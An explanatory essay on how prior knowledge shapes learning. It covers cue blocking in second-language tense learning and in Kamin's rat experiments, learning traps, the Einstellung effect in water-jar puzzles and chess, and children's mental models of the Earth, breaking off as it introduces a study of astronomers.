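People who already know one language don't need to relearn what a question is or that events have an order in time. In the first few months of a new language, adults learn faster than children, perhaps because they use deliberate strategies and carry over knowledge from their first language. Children overtake them later. *Older age of onset in child L2 acquisition can be facilitative* reports that, even among children, a later start can help Spanish speakers with English passives, such as "the ball was kicked".

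People who had spoken English and another language from birth scored slightly lower on the English quiz than people who had grown up with English alone. Hartshorne and his colleagues could account for this by assuming that the bilinguals heard 63% as much English as the monolinguals. If that is right, the bilinguals scored lower because they split their time between two languages, and knowing one need not make the other harder to learn.

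### "Yesterday I walk"

Adults who pick up a language without lessons often stop at a simple version of it, with few or no verb endings. They might say "yesterday I walk", which is wrong but clear. In "yesterday I walked", the *-ed* repeats information already given by "yesterday" and is much easier to miss. Adults know from their first language that words like "yesterday" reliably show when something happened, so they may never learn to use the ending. Psychologists use the term "blocking" for cases where one clue that already works keeps people from learning another.

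In *The Bounds of Adult Language Acquisition*, Ellis and Sagarra (2010) tried to produce this effect in under an hour by teaching some Latin to 54 English-speaking students who had never studied it. One group first learned the adverbs *hodie* (today) and *heri* (yesterday), another first learned the verb forms *cogito* (I think) and *cogitavi* (I thought), and a third had no such training. All three groups then practised on the same short sentences, such as *heri cogitavi*, in which the adverb and the verb indicated the same time.

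The students then judged when various phrases took place, on a scale from past to future. In some phrases the adverb and verb conflicted, as in *cogitabo heri*, "I will think yesterday", so that a student's judgment would show which word they relied on. Ellis and Sagarra calculated a weight for each word, near 1 if a group's average judgments followed it very strongly and near 0 if they hardly followed it at all. They later gave the same sentences and tests, without the early training, to 15 students whose first language was Chinese, which has no verb endings for tense.

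| Group | Weight on adverb | Weight on verb ending |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers, adverbs first | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| English speakers, verbs first | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| English speakers, no early training | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Chinese speakers, no early training | 0.91 | 0.29 |

The averages don't show that many of the untrained English speakers relied mainly on one kind of word. The groups had also studied different words in the first stage, so they differed in more than the order of their lessons. The future tense provides a fairer comparison, because nobody saw *cras* (tomorrow) or *cogitabo* (I will think) until the shared practice, when everybody saw them equally often. Students who started with adverbs still learned *cras* better, and those who started with verbs learned *cogitabo* better, so the early lessons had affected which kind of word they learned from.

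The Chinese students behaved much like English speakers who had learned the adverbs first, even though they knew English well enough to study at an American university. There were only 15 of them, so this result is suggestive at best. *Learned Attention in Adult Language Acquisition* (Ellis and Sagarra, 2011) followed it up with a more complicated set of Latin verbs. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, Chinese speakers learned the verb endings less well than speakers of Spanish or Russian, which have many such endings. The English speakers in the 2011 study learned adverbs more easily than endings. Learning the adverbs first interfered with learning the verbs, while learning the verbs first had a weaker effect on learning the adverbs.

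A recent replication casts doubt on part of this. *Revisiting Blocking Effects in Second Language Learning* (McManus, Bayas and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2010 experiment with the original materials and procedure, but students who began with verbs did not go on to pay more attention to verbs. Perhaps what students learn first matters less than the 2010 results suggested, and they pay more attention to adverbs mostly because adverbs are easier to notice. The comparisons between speakers of different languages don't depend on early training, so they remain the better evidence that a first language affects what people notice in a second.

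Adults learning a second language already understand adverbs such as "yesterday", and relying on them can keep adults from learning *-ed*. Ellis and Sagarra suggest that children don't have this problem because they learn the verb forms before they understand the adverbs well enough to rely on them. Two-year-olds can use words such as "will" and "did" to tell when something happens, but adding an adverb doesn't help them. At three, children can distinguish simple tenses but still confuse "before" and "after".

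Adults can learn verb endings in a second language if something draws their attention to them. In experiments, Chinese speakers became more sensitive to Latin verb endings after a short grammar lesson or after seeing them highlighted. Conversation alone seldom draws attention to endings, because listeners understand "yesterday I walk" and rarely correct it.

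## Which clues a learner notices

Blocking may explain why adults who know "yesterday" fail to learn *-ed*. Psychologists took the idea from experiments on rats in the 1960s.

### A light that came too late

In 1967 Kamin, in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, described how he had taught hungry rats to press a bar for food. While they pressed, he switched on a noise, a light or both for three minutes, and then gave them a half-second electric shock. Frightened rats press less. Kamin therefore measured their fear of a signal by dividing the number of presses during it by the total for those three minutes and the three minutes before. A score of 0.5 means that the signal made no difference, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing altogether. At the end he tested each group with the light alone:

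| Training, in order | Score for the light alone |
|---|---|
| 8 trials with light and noise | 0.05 |
| 16 with noise, then 8 with light and noise | 0.45 |
| 8 with light and noise, then 16 with noise | 0.25 |
| 24 with noise | 0.44 |

A rat that normally pressed 20 times in three minutes would press about once during the light if its only training had been eight trials with the noise and the light together. If it had first learned to fear the noise, it would still press about 16 times. Such rats reacted to the light no more than rats that had never been shocked after it.

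Two of the groups had the same 24 trials in opposite orders, so the difference between their scores (0.45 and 0.25) is an order effect, specifically a primacy effect. The rats that began with both signals waited four days longer between their last trial with the light and the test. Kamin found that such a delay weakens fear, so the difference would probably have been larger without it.

The block was stronger when the rats had learned the noise better. When Kamin stopped the noise training early, the rats learned something about the light. He could also prevent the block by playing the noise without shocks until the rats no longer feared it, before adding the light. Doing this after the rats had been trained with both signals together did not remove the block.

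### Learning from surprise

Kamin suggested that animals learn only from events that surprise them. By the time the light appeared, his rats already expected the shock. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule:

change in a clue's strength = learning rate × (outcome − combined strength of all the clues present)

A clue's strength is how much it leads the learner to expect the outcome. Suppose a rat hears a noise before each shock, and a strength of 1 means it fully expects the shock. With a learning rate of 0.3, each trial adds 30% of the strength still missing. The noise gains 0.3 on the first trial and 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, on the second, for a total of 0.51. After ten trials its strength is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, so the rat almost fully expects the shock.

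When the light joins the noise, only 3% of the shock is still unexpected. The light's associative strength rises by less than 0.01 on its first trial and never exceeds about 0.014, because the two signals share the remaining learning. If both signals had started from zero together, the light would have reached 0.5.

The rule also reproduces Kamin's order effect. If trials with both signals come first, the light reaches 0.5 and stays there while the noise, now presented alone, climbs to 1. A bigger outcome creates new surprise, so if the outcome doubles when the light is added, the light rises to about 0.51. Kamin had tried something similar by making the shock four times as strong when he added the light. Those rats scored 0.14 for the light, compared with 0.36 for rats that had received the strong shock throughout. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner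 model*, describe how researchers later applied the rule to people, including how they categorize things.

Under this rule, a learner can notice a clue and learn nothing from it. Kamin's rats noticed the light at first. Of 153 rats, 106 showed less fear when the light was first added to the noise than they had on the trial before, and only 17 showed more. Rats that had experienced the light and noise together eight times later learned about the light alone no faster than rats that had experienced them together once. They apparently learned nothing from the other seven trials, but this could be because they had stopped noticing the light or because the shock no longer surprised them.

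Ignoring the light would have harmed the rats only if the noise had stopped and the light had become their only warning.

### Fifteen failures

Kamin called blocking robust and easy to reproduce. But *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 experiments on rats and mice, none of which produced a statistically significant effect. The last was an exact repeat of a published experiment, with 60 rats and a plan registered in advance. Under standard assumptions about how large the effect might be, the combined results were almost eight times as probable if there was no blocking effect as if there was one.

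Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that most of these failures were to be expected. In ten of the experiments, the old clue and the added one were both sounds. According to several recent theories, animals tend to treat similar stimuli as a single new thing when they occur together, so what they know about one sound carries over only partly to the pair. In three other experiments, even the animals with no reason to show blocking hardly responded to the added clue, so blocking had little to reduce. The other two failures, both in mice, were unexpected.

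Maes, Krypotos and colleagues, in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, answered that many published experiments had found blocking with two clues of the same kind. They also checked five of their own experiments with two sounds. If the animals had treated the pair as something new, their response should have dropped when the second sound joined the first, but there was no significant drop. Soto's explanation is also hard to test on past results, because the theories do not fix in advance how similar two stimuli must be. Soto acknowledged that, as far as he knew, nobody had directly tested what his explanation predicts about blocking.

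Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, objected to other details. Maes and colleagues averaged the animals' responses over as many as ten test trials without shocks or food, while Kamin used only the first test trial. Differences between groups tend to shrink over such trials as animals learn that nothing follows the signal. Some of their clues were also much easier to notice than others, whereas Kamin's rats learned about his light and noise at similar speeds. Mice may also need more training. Soto cites *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (Sanderson, Jones and Austen, 2016) as evidence that a light blocks learning about a sound in mice only if training continues well after their responses have levelled off.

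The choice of comparison group could also matter. Maes and colleagues first trained their comparison animals on a different clue, often another sound, so that all the animals had equal experience of shocks or food. Suppose 60% of what the comparison animals learned carried over to the sound they later heard with the added clue. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the added clue would reach a strength of only 0.21 in that group, instead of 0.5. Blocking would still occur, but a small experiment could easily miss it.

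The exact repeat combined a light with a sound, so Soto's argument about similar stimuli does not apply to it. But neither group responded much to the light, so the experiment could not have detected blocking. It still shows that following a published procedure closely does not guarantee the published result. Both sides accept that blocking exists but disagree about how well anyone can predict when it will occur.

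Researchers often study blocking in people by asking them to judge causes. According to *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*, people who already know that one thing causes an outcome usually give little blame to a second thing that later appears alongside it. The effect can be small. In an experiment with 200 people in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, blocked foods got an average allergy rating of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for other foods. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* found no blocking among adults finding their way around a virtual maze. Blocking may therefore explain why learners miss a particular clue, but that explanation needs to be tested.

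### An old clue that keeps its weight

Learners sometimes need to give an old clue less weight when they discover a better one. In *Sticky Models*, Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025) tested whether 784 people in the United States would do so. Participants played entrepreneurs who had to work out which projects were likely to succeed. Each project had a colour (blue or green) and a playing-card suit (diamonds or clubs).

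Everyone studied the same 40 past projects. At first, some people saw only the colours and the results, while others saw only the suits and the results. The missing column then appeared, so that everyone had the full table. The success rates that Grass and colleagues give imply these totals:

| | Diamonds | Clubs |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 12 of 15 succeeded | 1 of 5 succeeded |
| Green | 4 of 5 succeeded | 3 of 15 succeeded |

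Projects with diamonds had an 80% success rate and those with clubs had a 20% success rate, whatever their colour. Blue projects succeeded more often than green ones (65% against 35%) only because more of them had diamonds. People who started with colour had correctly learned from their data that blue projects did better, but they should have stopped relying on colour once they saw the suits.

Many did not drop it completely. People who started with the suits estimated, on average, that colour changed the chance of success by 4.7 percentage points. Those who started with colour gave an average estimate 2.6 points higher, a difference of about 50%, and were more likely to think that colour mattered at all (79% against 69%).

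The people who started with colour learned as much about the suits as everyone else, so this is different from blocking. But both groups thought that the suit changed the chance of success by about 30 points, when the true figure was 60. The order in which people saw the columns therefore explains only a small part of their mistakes.

The effect of order appeared only among people who spent relatively little time on the full table. Grass and colleagues split the participants in half by how long they spent on the second stage compared with the first. In the half that spent relatively less time revising, starting with colour raised colour's estimated effect by about 4.9 points. In the other half the difference was about 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

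This does not prove that taking more time would have fixed the problem, because people chose how long to spend, and those who hurried may also have used poorer methods. The effect was largest among people who counted successes but ignored how many projects had failed, although time still mattered after Grass and colleagues adjusted for these differences in method. The researchers had planned to measure effort by whether people reopened the table, but a technical fault lost some of those records, so they used time instead.

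The experiment also found no significant effect on how much people would pay to keep the project they preferred. Most people finished in less than half an hour, so the experiment cannot show whether the old belief would have lasted. Partial information may sometimes do more damage than it did here. *Learning-Induced Changes in Attentional Allocation during Categorization* cites work by Blair and Homa in which people trained on incomplete information did worse than people with no training.

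### Bees that nobody approaches

The entrepreneurs had all the evidence and could have corrected themselves by studying it longer. More study does not help when feedback is contingent, as it was for the diners who never reordered a dish that had disappointed them. In 2018 the psychologists Rich and Gureckis showed how contingent feedback can create a "learning trap", in which a learner forms a rule that is too simple, avoids everything that is bad according to that rule, and so never finds out that some of those things are good.

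In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) used a version of their task to test whether early experience makes the trap more likely. They recruited 456 people online to play beekeepers. Each cartoon bee had two or six legs, one or two pairs of wings, and a striped or dotted body. Participants gained 1 point for approaching a safe bee, lost 3 for approaching a dangerous one, and got nothing for avoiding a bee.

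Two of the three features mattered, and a bee was dangerous only if it had the wrong version of both. For one player, for example, the dangerous bees might be those with two legs and dotted bodies:

| | Striped body | Dotted body |
|---|---|---|
| Six legs | Safe | Safe |
| Two legs | Safe | Dangerous |

Someone who believes that all two-legged bees are dangerous will avoid every dangerous bee, but will also miss the two-legged bees with stripes, which are safe. In a typical round of 16 bees, four of each kind, the correct rule earns 12 points and the simple rule earns 8. The player sees no sign of the missing 4 points, because nothing happens when they avoid a bee.

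Liu and colleagues varied the order of the first 24 bees. In the order meant to promote the trap, players saw only six-legged bees and dangerous two-legged ones for the first 18 trials, so "avoid two legs" worked every time. The next six bees were all two-legged and safe, but players who trusted the rule avoided them and so didn't learn that they were safe. In the order meant to protect against the trap, players saw every kind of safe bee before the first dangerous one. A third order was random. After these 24 bees, everyone saw all the kinds equally often.

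A mistake with a two-legged striped bee lost three points and a success earned only one, but when the first of these bees appeared in the trap-promoting order, 28 of them were still to come. If one safe encounter was enough to correct the rule, a test could earn up to 28 points and lose only 3, so it was worth making if the player thought there was even a 10% chance that the bee was safe. The players did not have this calculation in front of them, but it shows how much a learner can miss by avoiding a small risk over and over.

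Half of the players saw whether a bee was safe even when they avoided it, which psychologists call full feedback. The other half found out only about the bees they approached. After 96 learning trials, Liu and colleagues gave everyone 16 test trials without feedback and worked out which rule each player was following:

| Feedback and opening order | Simple rule | Correct rule | No clear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
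| Contingent, random | 21.3% | 48% | 30.7% |
| Contingent, trap-promoting | 42.7% | 40% | 17.3% |
| Contingent, protective | 28.9% | 54% | 17.1% |
| Full, random | 5.3% | 72% | 22.7% |
| Full, trap-promoting | 8% | 72% | 20% |
| Full, protective | 3.7% | 83.8% | 12.5% |

With contingent feedback, the trap-promoting order doubled the share of players who ended up with the simple rule. With full feedback, few players used that rule after any of the openings. A bad start therefore had a lasting effect mainly when players could avoid evidence against the rule.

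The protective order did no better than the random one. The small differences between them under contingent feedback could be due to chance, and a revised version in which dangerous bees appeared more often did not help either. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with abstract shapes, the trap-promoting order again increased use of the simple rule. The protective order reduced it this time, but still did not lead more people to the correct rule. Seeing every kind of safe bee early is apparently not enough to make people combine two features.

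Under contingent feedback, players who mostly followed the simple rule finished with an average of 98 points, and those who mostly followed the correct rule with 123. Everyone started with 50, so the simple rule earned about a third less. Players with no clear rule finished with only 85. The trap-promoting order produced fewer of these players, but also fewer who found the correct rule. If we apply these averages to the shares in the table, the random and trap-promoting orders both give a mean of about 106 points. The trap lowered the scores of players who would otherwise have found the correct rule and raised the scores of those who would have found none.

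Liu and colleagues also used a mathematical model to estimate from players' choices how much attention the players paid to each feature. The estimates were most uneven after the trap-promoting order with contingent feedback. This fits the idea that early experience narrows attention, but the evidence is indirect because the model infers attention from the same choices that reveal the rule. Tracking players' eyes would be a better test.

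### Ways out of the trap

The kind of mistake matters as well as the order of lessons. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the payoffs were reversed, so that approaching three kinds of bee lost 1 point and approaching the fourth gained 3. Far fewer people fell into the trap. They may have worried less about small losses, but they also got better feedback. Players who used a rule based on one feature now approached some bees they should have avoided, and they lost a point each time, which exposed the mistake.

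People who have fallen into a learning trap also tend to miss later changes in the rules. If a kind of bee they approach becomes dangerous, they will find out when they lose 3 points, but they get no feedback if a kind they avoid becomes safe. A change in a feature they have stopped watching is also easy to overlook, even when feedback is available.

Children seem to be better protected. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Blanco, Turner and Sloutsky in which the feature that mattered changed without warning. Children had attended to more of the features from the beginning and were less likely than adults to miss the change. *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning* describes a trade-off in which adults save effort by attending to as few clues as possible, while children keep more information that may turn out to be useful. But broad attention is not enough on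 its own. The beekeepers with no clear rule spread their attention about as widely as those who found the correct one, but often failed to learn which combinations were dangerous.

A learner could get the missing feedback by watching other people, as long as they try what the learner avoids. Someone who avoids all two-legged bees would learn nothing from a companion with the same rule. But a companion who wrongly avoids all dotted bees would still approach the two-legged striped ones, and each could discover their own mistake by watching the other. People may therefore learn more from each other if they started with different experiences, even if all of them are wrong.

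The learner must also notice how the other person's results relate to their own rule, and interpret them fairly. Grass and colleagues cite a study of seaweed farmers who paid no attention to the size of the pods they planted, although it affected their harvest. The farmers did not change what they did after seeing data from trials with different pod sizes. They improved only after researchers gave them a summary that pointed out the connection.

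## Familiar methods that hide better ones

The beekeepers kept their mistaken belief because they avoided the bees they could have learned from. People can also miss a better option even when they have everything they need to find it, because they first reach an answer using a method they already know. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for an attitude or setting.

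### Three jars of water

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with an arithmetic puzzle. You have three unmarked jars, A, B and C, that hold 21, 127 and 3 units of water, and you must measure out exactly 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves B − A − 2C = 100.

After several puzzles with this solution, Luchins gave people two other kinds:

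| Jars A, B and C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

Both methods work in the second row, but only the short one works in the third. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, report that over 80% of people who had done the practice puzzles kept using the long method when both worked, and 64% failed the puzzle that needed the short one. Only 5% of people who had skipped the practice puzzles failed that puzzle.

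Luchins had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before they reached the puzzles with a short solution. More than half of them then used the short solution, though others took the words as one more thing to remember. Most other remedies did little, including the real jars and water that Luchins and Edith Luchins tried in 1950. Time pressure strengthened the habit of using the familiar method. When Luchins told 98 schoolchildren that their speed would count towards their grades, only three solved the puzzle that needed the short method.

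Using the long method when both work isn't necessarily a mistake. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that a practised person can finish B − A − 2C in a few seconds, and would probably take longer to stop and look for something shorter. But a habit can persist even when it is clearly slower. Shulman let ten hungry rats learn a short path to food, then used a harness to make them take a long zigzag path about fifty times. Once the harness was removed, they took the long path much more often than they had before the forced runs.

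### Forty puzzles instead of five

Luchins believed that practice beyond the first puzzle made no difference, but he gave no systematic evidence for this. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested it on 81 students who did not know the puzzles:

| Practice puzzles | Time on the last one | Used the short method on both puzzles that allowed it | Solved the puzzle that required it |
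|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 32 seconds | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 41 seconds | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 26 seconds | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 22 seconds | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 18 seconds | 7% | 43% |

More practice generally made people faster with the long method and less likely to find the short one. One practice puzzle was enough to stop most people from using the short method when either method worked, but it took 20 or more before many failed the puzzle that required the short method. Each group had only about 13 students, and those who did 40 puzzles may also have been tired or bored.

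After five practice puzzles, nobody in this experiment failed the puzzle that required the short method, whereas most of Luchins's participants did. The people and procedures differed, so it is hard to say why. Overlooking a shortcut seems to be a more reliable effect than being unable to find another method.

### The mate that masters missed

People solving water-jar puzzles had only ten minutes to get used to a method, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet turned to chess players, who have spent years learning theirs. They showed players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shortest. One was a five-move "smothered mate", a pattern young players learn early, in which a player sacrifices the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces. The other took only three moves but was less familiar.

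Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. All six Grand Masters found the three-move mate. So did three of the six International Masters and two of the 11 Masters, but none of the 11 Candidate Masters, the lowest of these four ranks, found it. When Bilalić and colleagues moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the shorter mate found it.

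Chess ratings made it possible to measure the cost. The average rating is 1500, with a standard deviation of 200 points. Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players only the version without the smothered mate and compared them with experts who had faced both solutions. They repeated this with new experts, the same weaker players and four other positions:

| Experts, familiar solution present / weaker players, familiar solution absent | First position | Four other positions |
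|---|---|---|
| International Masters / Class A | 50% / 63% | 92% / 91% |
| Masters / Class B | 18% / 13% | 69% / 66% |
| Candidate Masters / Class C | 0% / 0% | 35% / 47% |

The 92% includes some Grand Masters. The weaker players in each row are rated about three standard deviations, or 600 points, below the experts. By the standard rating formula, someone 600 points weaker can expect to score about 3% against the stronger player. Twelve other experts who looked at both solutions to the first position guessed that 74% of Masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% did.

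This figure measures how well people found particular moves, not how well they would play a whole game. It may also include the effect of stopping early, since players who missed the three-move mate had searched for only eight or nine seconds. In a later experiment, experts who saw only the version without the smothered mate took 37 seconds to find the three-move mate, but they had to keep looking because they had no other answer. Bilalić and colleagues reply that the successful players had searched no longer than the others. That shows stronger players find the mate faster, but not that more time wouldn't have helped weaker ones.

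Eye movements are better evidence that the familiar idea also affected the search itself. In another experiment, reported in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tracked the eyes of Candidate Masters working on the same position. The players said they were looking for a shorter mate, but they kept looking back at squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one. This is more direct evidence of narrowed attention than the estimates for the beekeepers, which came from their choices. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) also found that experts who had just failed on the first version took 78 seconds to solve the second, about twice as long as those who came to it fresh.

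Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also found that a familiar solution drew players' attention away from a better one. But when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. Players who see a smothered mate have no such reason to look elsewhere, because it wins the game.

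But players don't always notice when a familiar move is bad. In one of the four other positions Bilalić and colleagues used, the familiar move led to a forced loss, yet only 13% of Candidate Masters found the right move.

An earlier chess experiment by Pertti Saariluoma is closer to path dependence. He used a position with a smothered mate and two shorter solutions, and 10 of 12 players missed both shorter ones. Half of the players then practised one shorter solution and half practised the other. When they saw the original position again, each group used the solution it had practised and overlooked the other.

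### Does expertise help?

Within chess, the familiar solution affected stronger players less, partly because they sometimes saw the best move at once. Even when they didn't, International Masters and Grand Masters later found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters. The difficulty of the position also mattered. All the experts solved an easier fifth position, where the familiar solution misled only average players.

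Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise is the remedy for inflexibility. The strongest players probably also knew the rarer patterns better, so we can't tell from these results whether they were more flexible in general. In a third experiment, the researchers tried to reduce that advantage by testing 12 players who specialised in the same opening. The players first had to reject a standard plan because of where a bishop stood. In the next position the bishop stood on the same square, but other changes made the plan good again. Four of the five Grand Masters found it, and none of the seven others did.

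Expertise can be more of a hindrance when the task itself changes. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study in which bridge experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in the rules, although the experts still played better. In another study, people who knew more about baseball did worse at a word puzzle whose clues wrongly suggested baseball terms. Bilalić and colleagues regard these as different tasks from the ones the experts had mastered. That is fair, but it means the advantage of expertise may depend on the old rules still applying.

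### Melodies made from old parts

The same stored knowledge also makes new things easier to learn. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026) propose that people remember a sequence as a short recipe, or "program". For example, the notes D, E, F, G become "start at D and go up three steps". Learners keep useful recipes in a mental library and build later sequences from them. A stored recipe saves memory, because the learner can refer to it without spelling it out, and shortens the search, because it is one of the first things they try.

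In a simplified version of their model, a part's chance of being used next is proportional to how often the learner has used it before, and inventing a new part is treated as an option used once before. If a learner has used one part three times and another once, the chances are 3/5 for the first, 1/5 for the second and 1/5 for a new part. In the most efficient code, an item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so recording the first part takes about 0.7 bits and the second about 2.3. A new part takes about 2.3 bits plus the bits needed to describe it.

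As in Pólya's urn, these counts alone would not make order matter. It matters in the full model mainly because the learner can consider only a few recipes at a time and revise only a few earlier choices. So a poor first description of a melody may stay in the library and influence how the learner describes the next one.

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues recruited 96 people online. Each person worked through five melodies, each divided into six segments of about 15 notes. They copied each of the first five segments note by note with visual cues and then tried to recall it, before predicting the sixth. On average they got 46% of the recalled notes wrong, compared with 83% for random guessing. Their mistakes often made the melody simpler, and they tended to pause where the model started a new part.

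The researchers compared five models of how each person chose notes during recall:

| Model | What the learner can reuse | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Runs of a single note | 3 |
| Chunking | Exact strings of notes | 2 |
| Fixed grammar | General rules, but nothing learned from earlier melodies | 17 |
| One library | Recipes shared by all melodies | 21 |
| Two libraries | Recipes for the current melody and recipes for all melodies | 53 |

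The model with two libraries also predicted people's continuations best. However, its predicted error rates correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.23), so it explained about 5% of the differences between people in how well they continued a melody. The 17 people whom the fixed grammar fitted best showed little sign that earlier melodies affected how they stored later ones.

The experiment did not compare people who learned the same melodies in different orders, so its evidence for path dependence is only that a path-dependent model fits well. Zhou and colleagues predict, but have not yet tested, that people who meet the basic parts early should build richer libraries and learn later sequences more efficiently than people who meet the same material in a less helpful order.

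They also predict that time pressure or a second task should make people rely more on what they have stored. The recent work they cite fits this prediction, and so do Luchins's speed tests, but nobody has yet tested it with the melodies.

### When a stored method pays

A stored method saves time on familiar problems and loses time on those where it misleads. Let g be the time it saves on each familiar problem compared with a fresh search, L the time it loses on each misleading one, and r the share of problems that mislead. The method pays on average when

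(1 − r) × g > r × L, or r < g/(g + L).

If a method saves 40 seconds on each familiar problem and loses 120 on each misleading one, it saves time overall as long as fewer than a quarter of the problems are misleading. Learning the method also takes time, so, as with retraining typists, the total saving has to be at least as large as the time spent learning.

People can also use the stored method and then check for something better. Suppose that a check takes 5 seconds and catches half of the misleading problems in time to avoid the loss. The average time saved per problem, compared with always searching afresh, would be:

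| Share of problems that mislead | Stored method, no check | Stored method with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 10% | 24 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 20% | 8 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 30% | −8 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 40% | −24 seconds | −5 seconds |

With these numbers, checking is worthwhile when more than about 8% of problems are misleading, and a fresh search is better above 35%. This depends on how good the check is. The Candidate Masters did check, but they kept looking at the same squares and caught nothing. For the water-jar puzzles that both methods solve, L is at most a few seconds, so Shulman's advice not to look is probably right.

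A learner has to estimate r from experience, which is difficult when the old method still produces an answer. Someone who solves a puzzle the long way gets the right amount of water and has no reason to think the method misled them. A puzzle on which the method fails is much more informative. In the experiment by Crooks and McNeil, 24 of the 81 students used the short method on both puzzles that allowed it before they reached the one that required it, and 44 did so afterwards. The change was smaller in one group of Luchins's college students, whose long solutions fell only from 77% to somewhat under 70%.

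## Children's ideas of the Earth and of motion

People can also keep getting right answers from wrong ideas about the world. A child who thinks the Earth is flat can walk to school and build a sandcastle without any problem. Someone who thinks things move only while being pushed will correctly predict how most furniture behaves. Children have used such ideas successfully for years before a teacher contradicts them, and psychologists disagree about how much the old ideas affect how children understand the lesson.

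### Sixty children draw the Earth

In *Mental models of the earth* (1992), Vosniadou and Brewer interviewed 60 children at a school in Urbana, Illinois, 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades (average ages about 7, 10 and 11). They asked the children to draw the Earth, the sky and some people, then asked questions such as "What is the shape of the earth?" and "What is below the earth?" They also asked where someone who kept walking straight ahead for days would end up.

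Most children began by drawing a circle, but many then said that someone who kept walking would fall off. According to Jeremy Dean's summary of the study, *How Children Learn the Earth Isn’t Flat*, some expected the walker to land on another planet. To make sense of such answers, Vosniadou and Brewer worked out how a child who consistently held a particular picture of the Earth would answer each question. They then looked for the picture that matched each child's answers, allowing one mismatch if the child might have misunderstood the question.

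| How the child pictured the Earth | First grade | Third grade | Fifth grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sphere with people all around it | 3 | 8 | 12 | 23 |
| A sphere with a flattened top, where people live | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| A hollow sphere with people on flat ground inside | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Two Earths, a flat one here and a round one in the sky | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| A flat disc or rectangle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
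| No consistent picture | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

Only two children described a plain flat Earth. Another 24 combined flat ground with a round Earth in what Vosniadou and Brewer call synthetic models. The hollow sphere model became more common with age, as we would expect if children invent it to accommodate what they learn at school. But the researchers interviewed each child only once, so they did not observe any child moving from one model to the next.

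### How people end up inside the ball

*Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1994), a second paper on the same children, explains where the hollow sphere comes from. The explanation begins with a child who believes that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. For this child, the Earth is the ground, held up by more ground underneath. Then a teacher says that the Earth is a ball in space.

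A child who is told that the Earth is a ball may already believe that the ground is flat and that things fall without support. If the child keeps both beliefs, the ball has to be a second Earth, up in the sky and separate from the one underfoot. A child who accepts that we live on the ball has to give up the idea that the Earth needs support, but may still think that people do. In that case, anyone on the underside would fall off. The outside of a ball is also curved, while the ground looks flat. The child can solve both problems by putting people inside the ball, on a flat floor across the middle, with the sky in the top half. The child has then accepted what the teacher said and changed only one belief, about what holds up the Earth.

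Children's ideas about the Earth's shape then make it harder for them to learn why there is day and night. Seven of the 12 children who pictured a hollow Earth could not clearly and consistently explain day and night. Some children divided the inside into a "day side" and a "night side". None of the children who pictured a flat Earth or two Earths said that night comes because the Earth turns, although only eight of them had answered clearly enough on both subjects to compare. Even among the 23 children who pictured a sphere, all 13 who said that it turns described it as turning head over heels, perhaps because they still thought of the sun as overhead by day and underneath at night. Only one of the 60 children came close to the scientific explanation.

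### Astronomers take the test

Gavin Nobes, Georgia Panagiotaki and their colleagues think the questions themselves produced most of these odd pictures. Nobes and Panagiotaki (2009), in *Mental models or methodological artefacts*, found that adults also gave "naive" answers to the children's test, but far fewer when the wording was clearer. Because some of those adults may not have known much about the Earth, Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022), in *Astronomers’ representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, gave the original questions to 44 astronomers at the Paris and Toulouse observatories.

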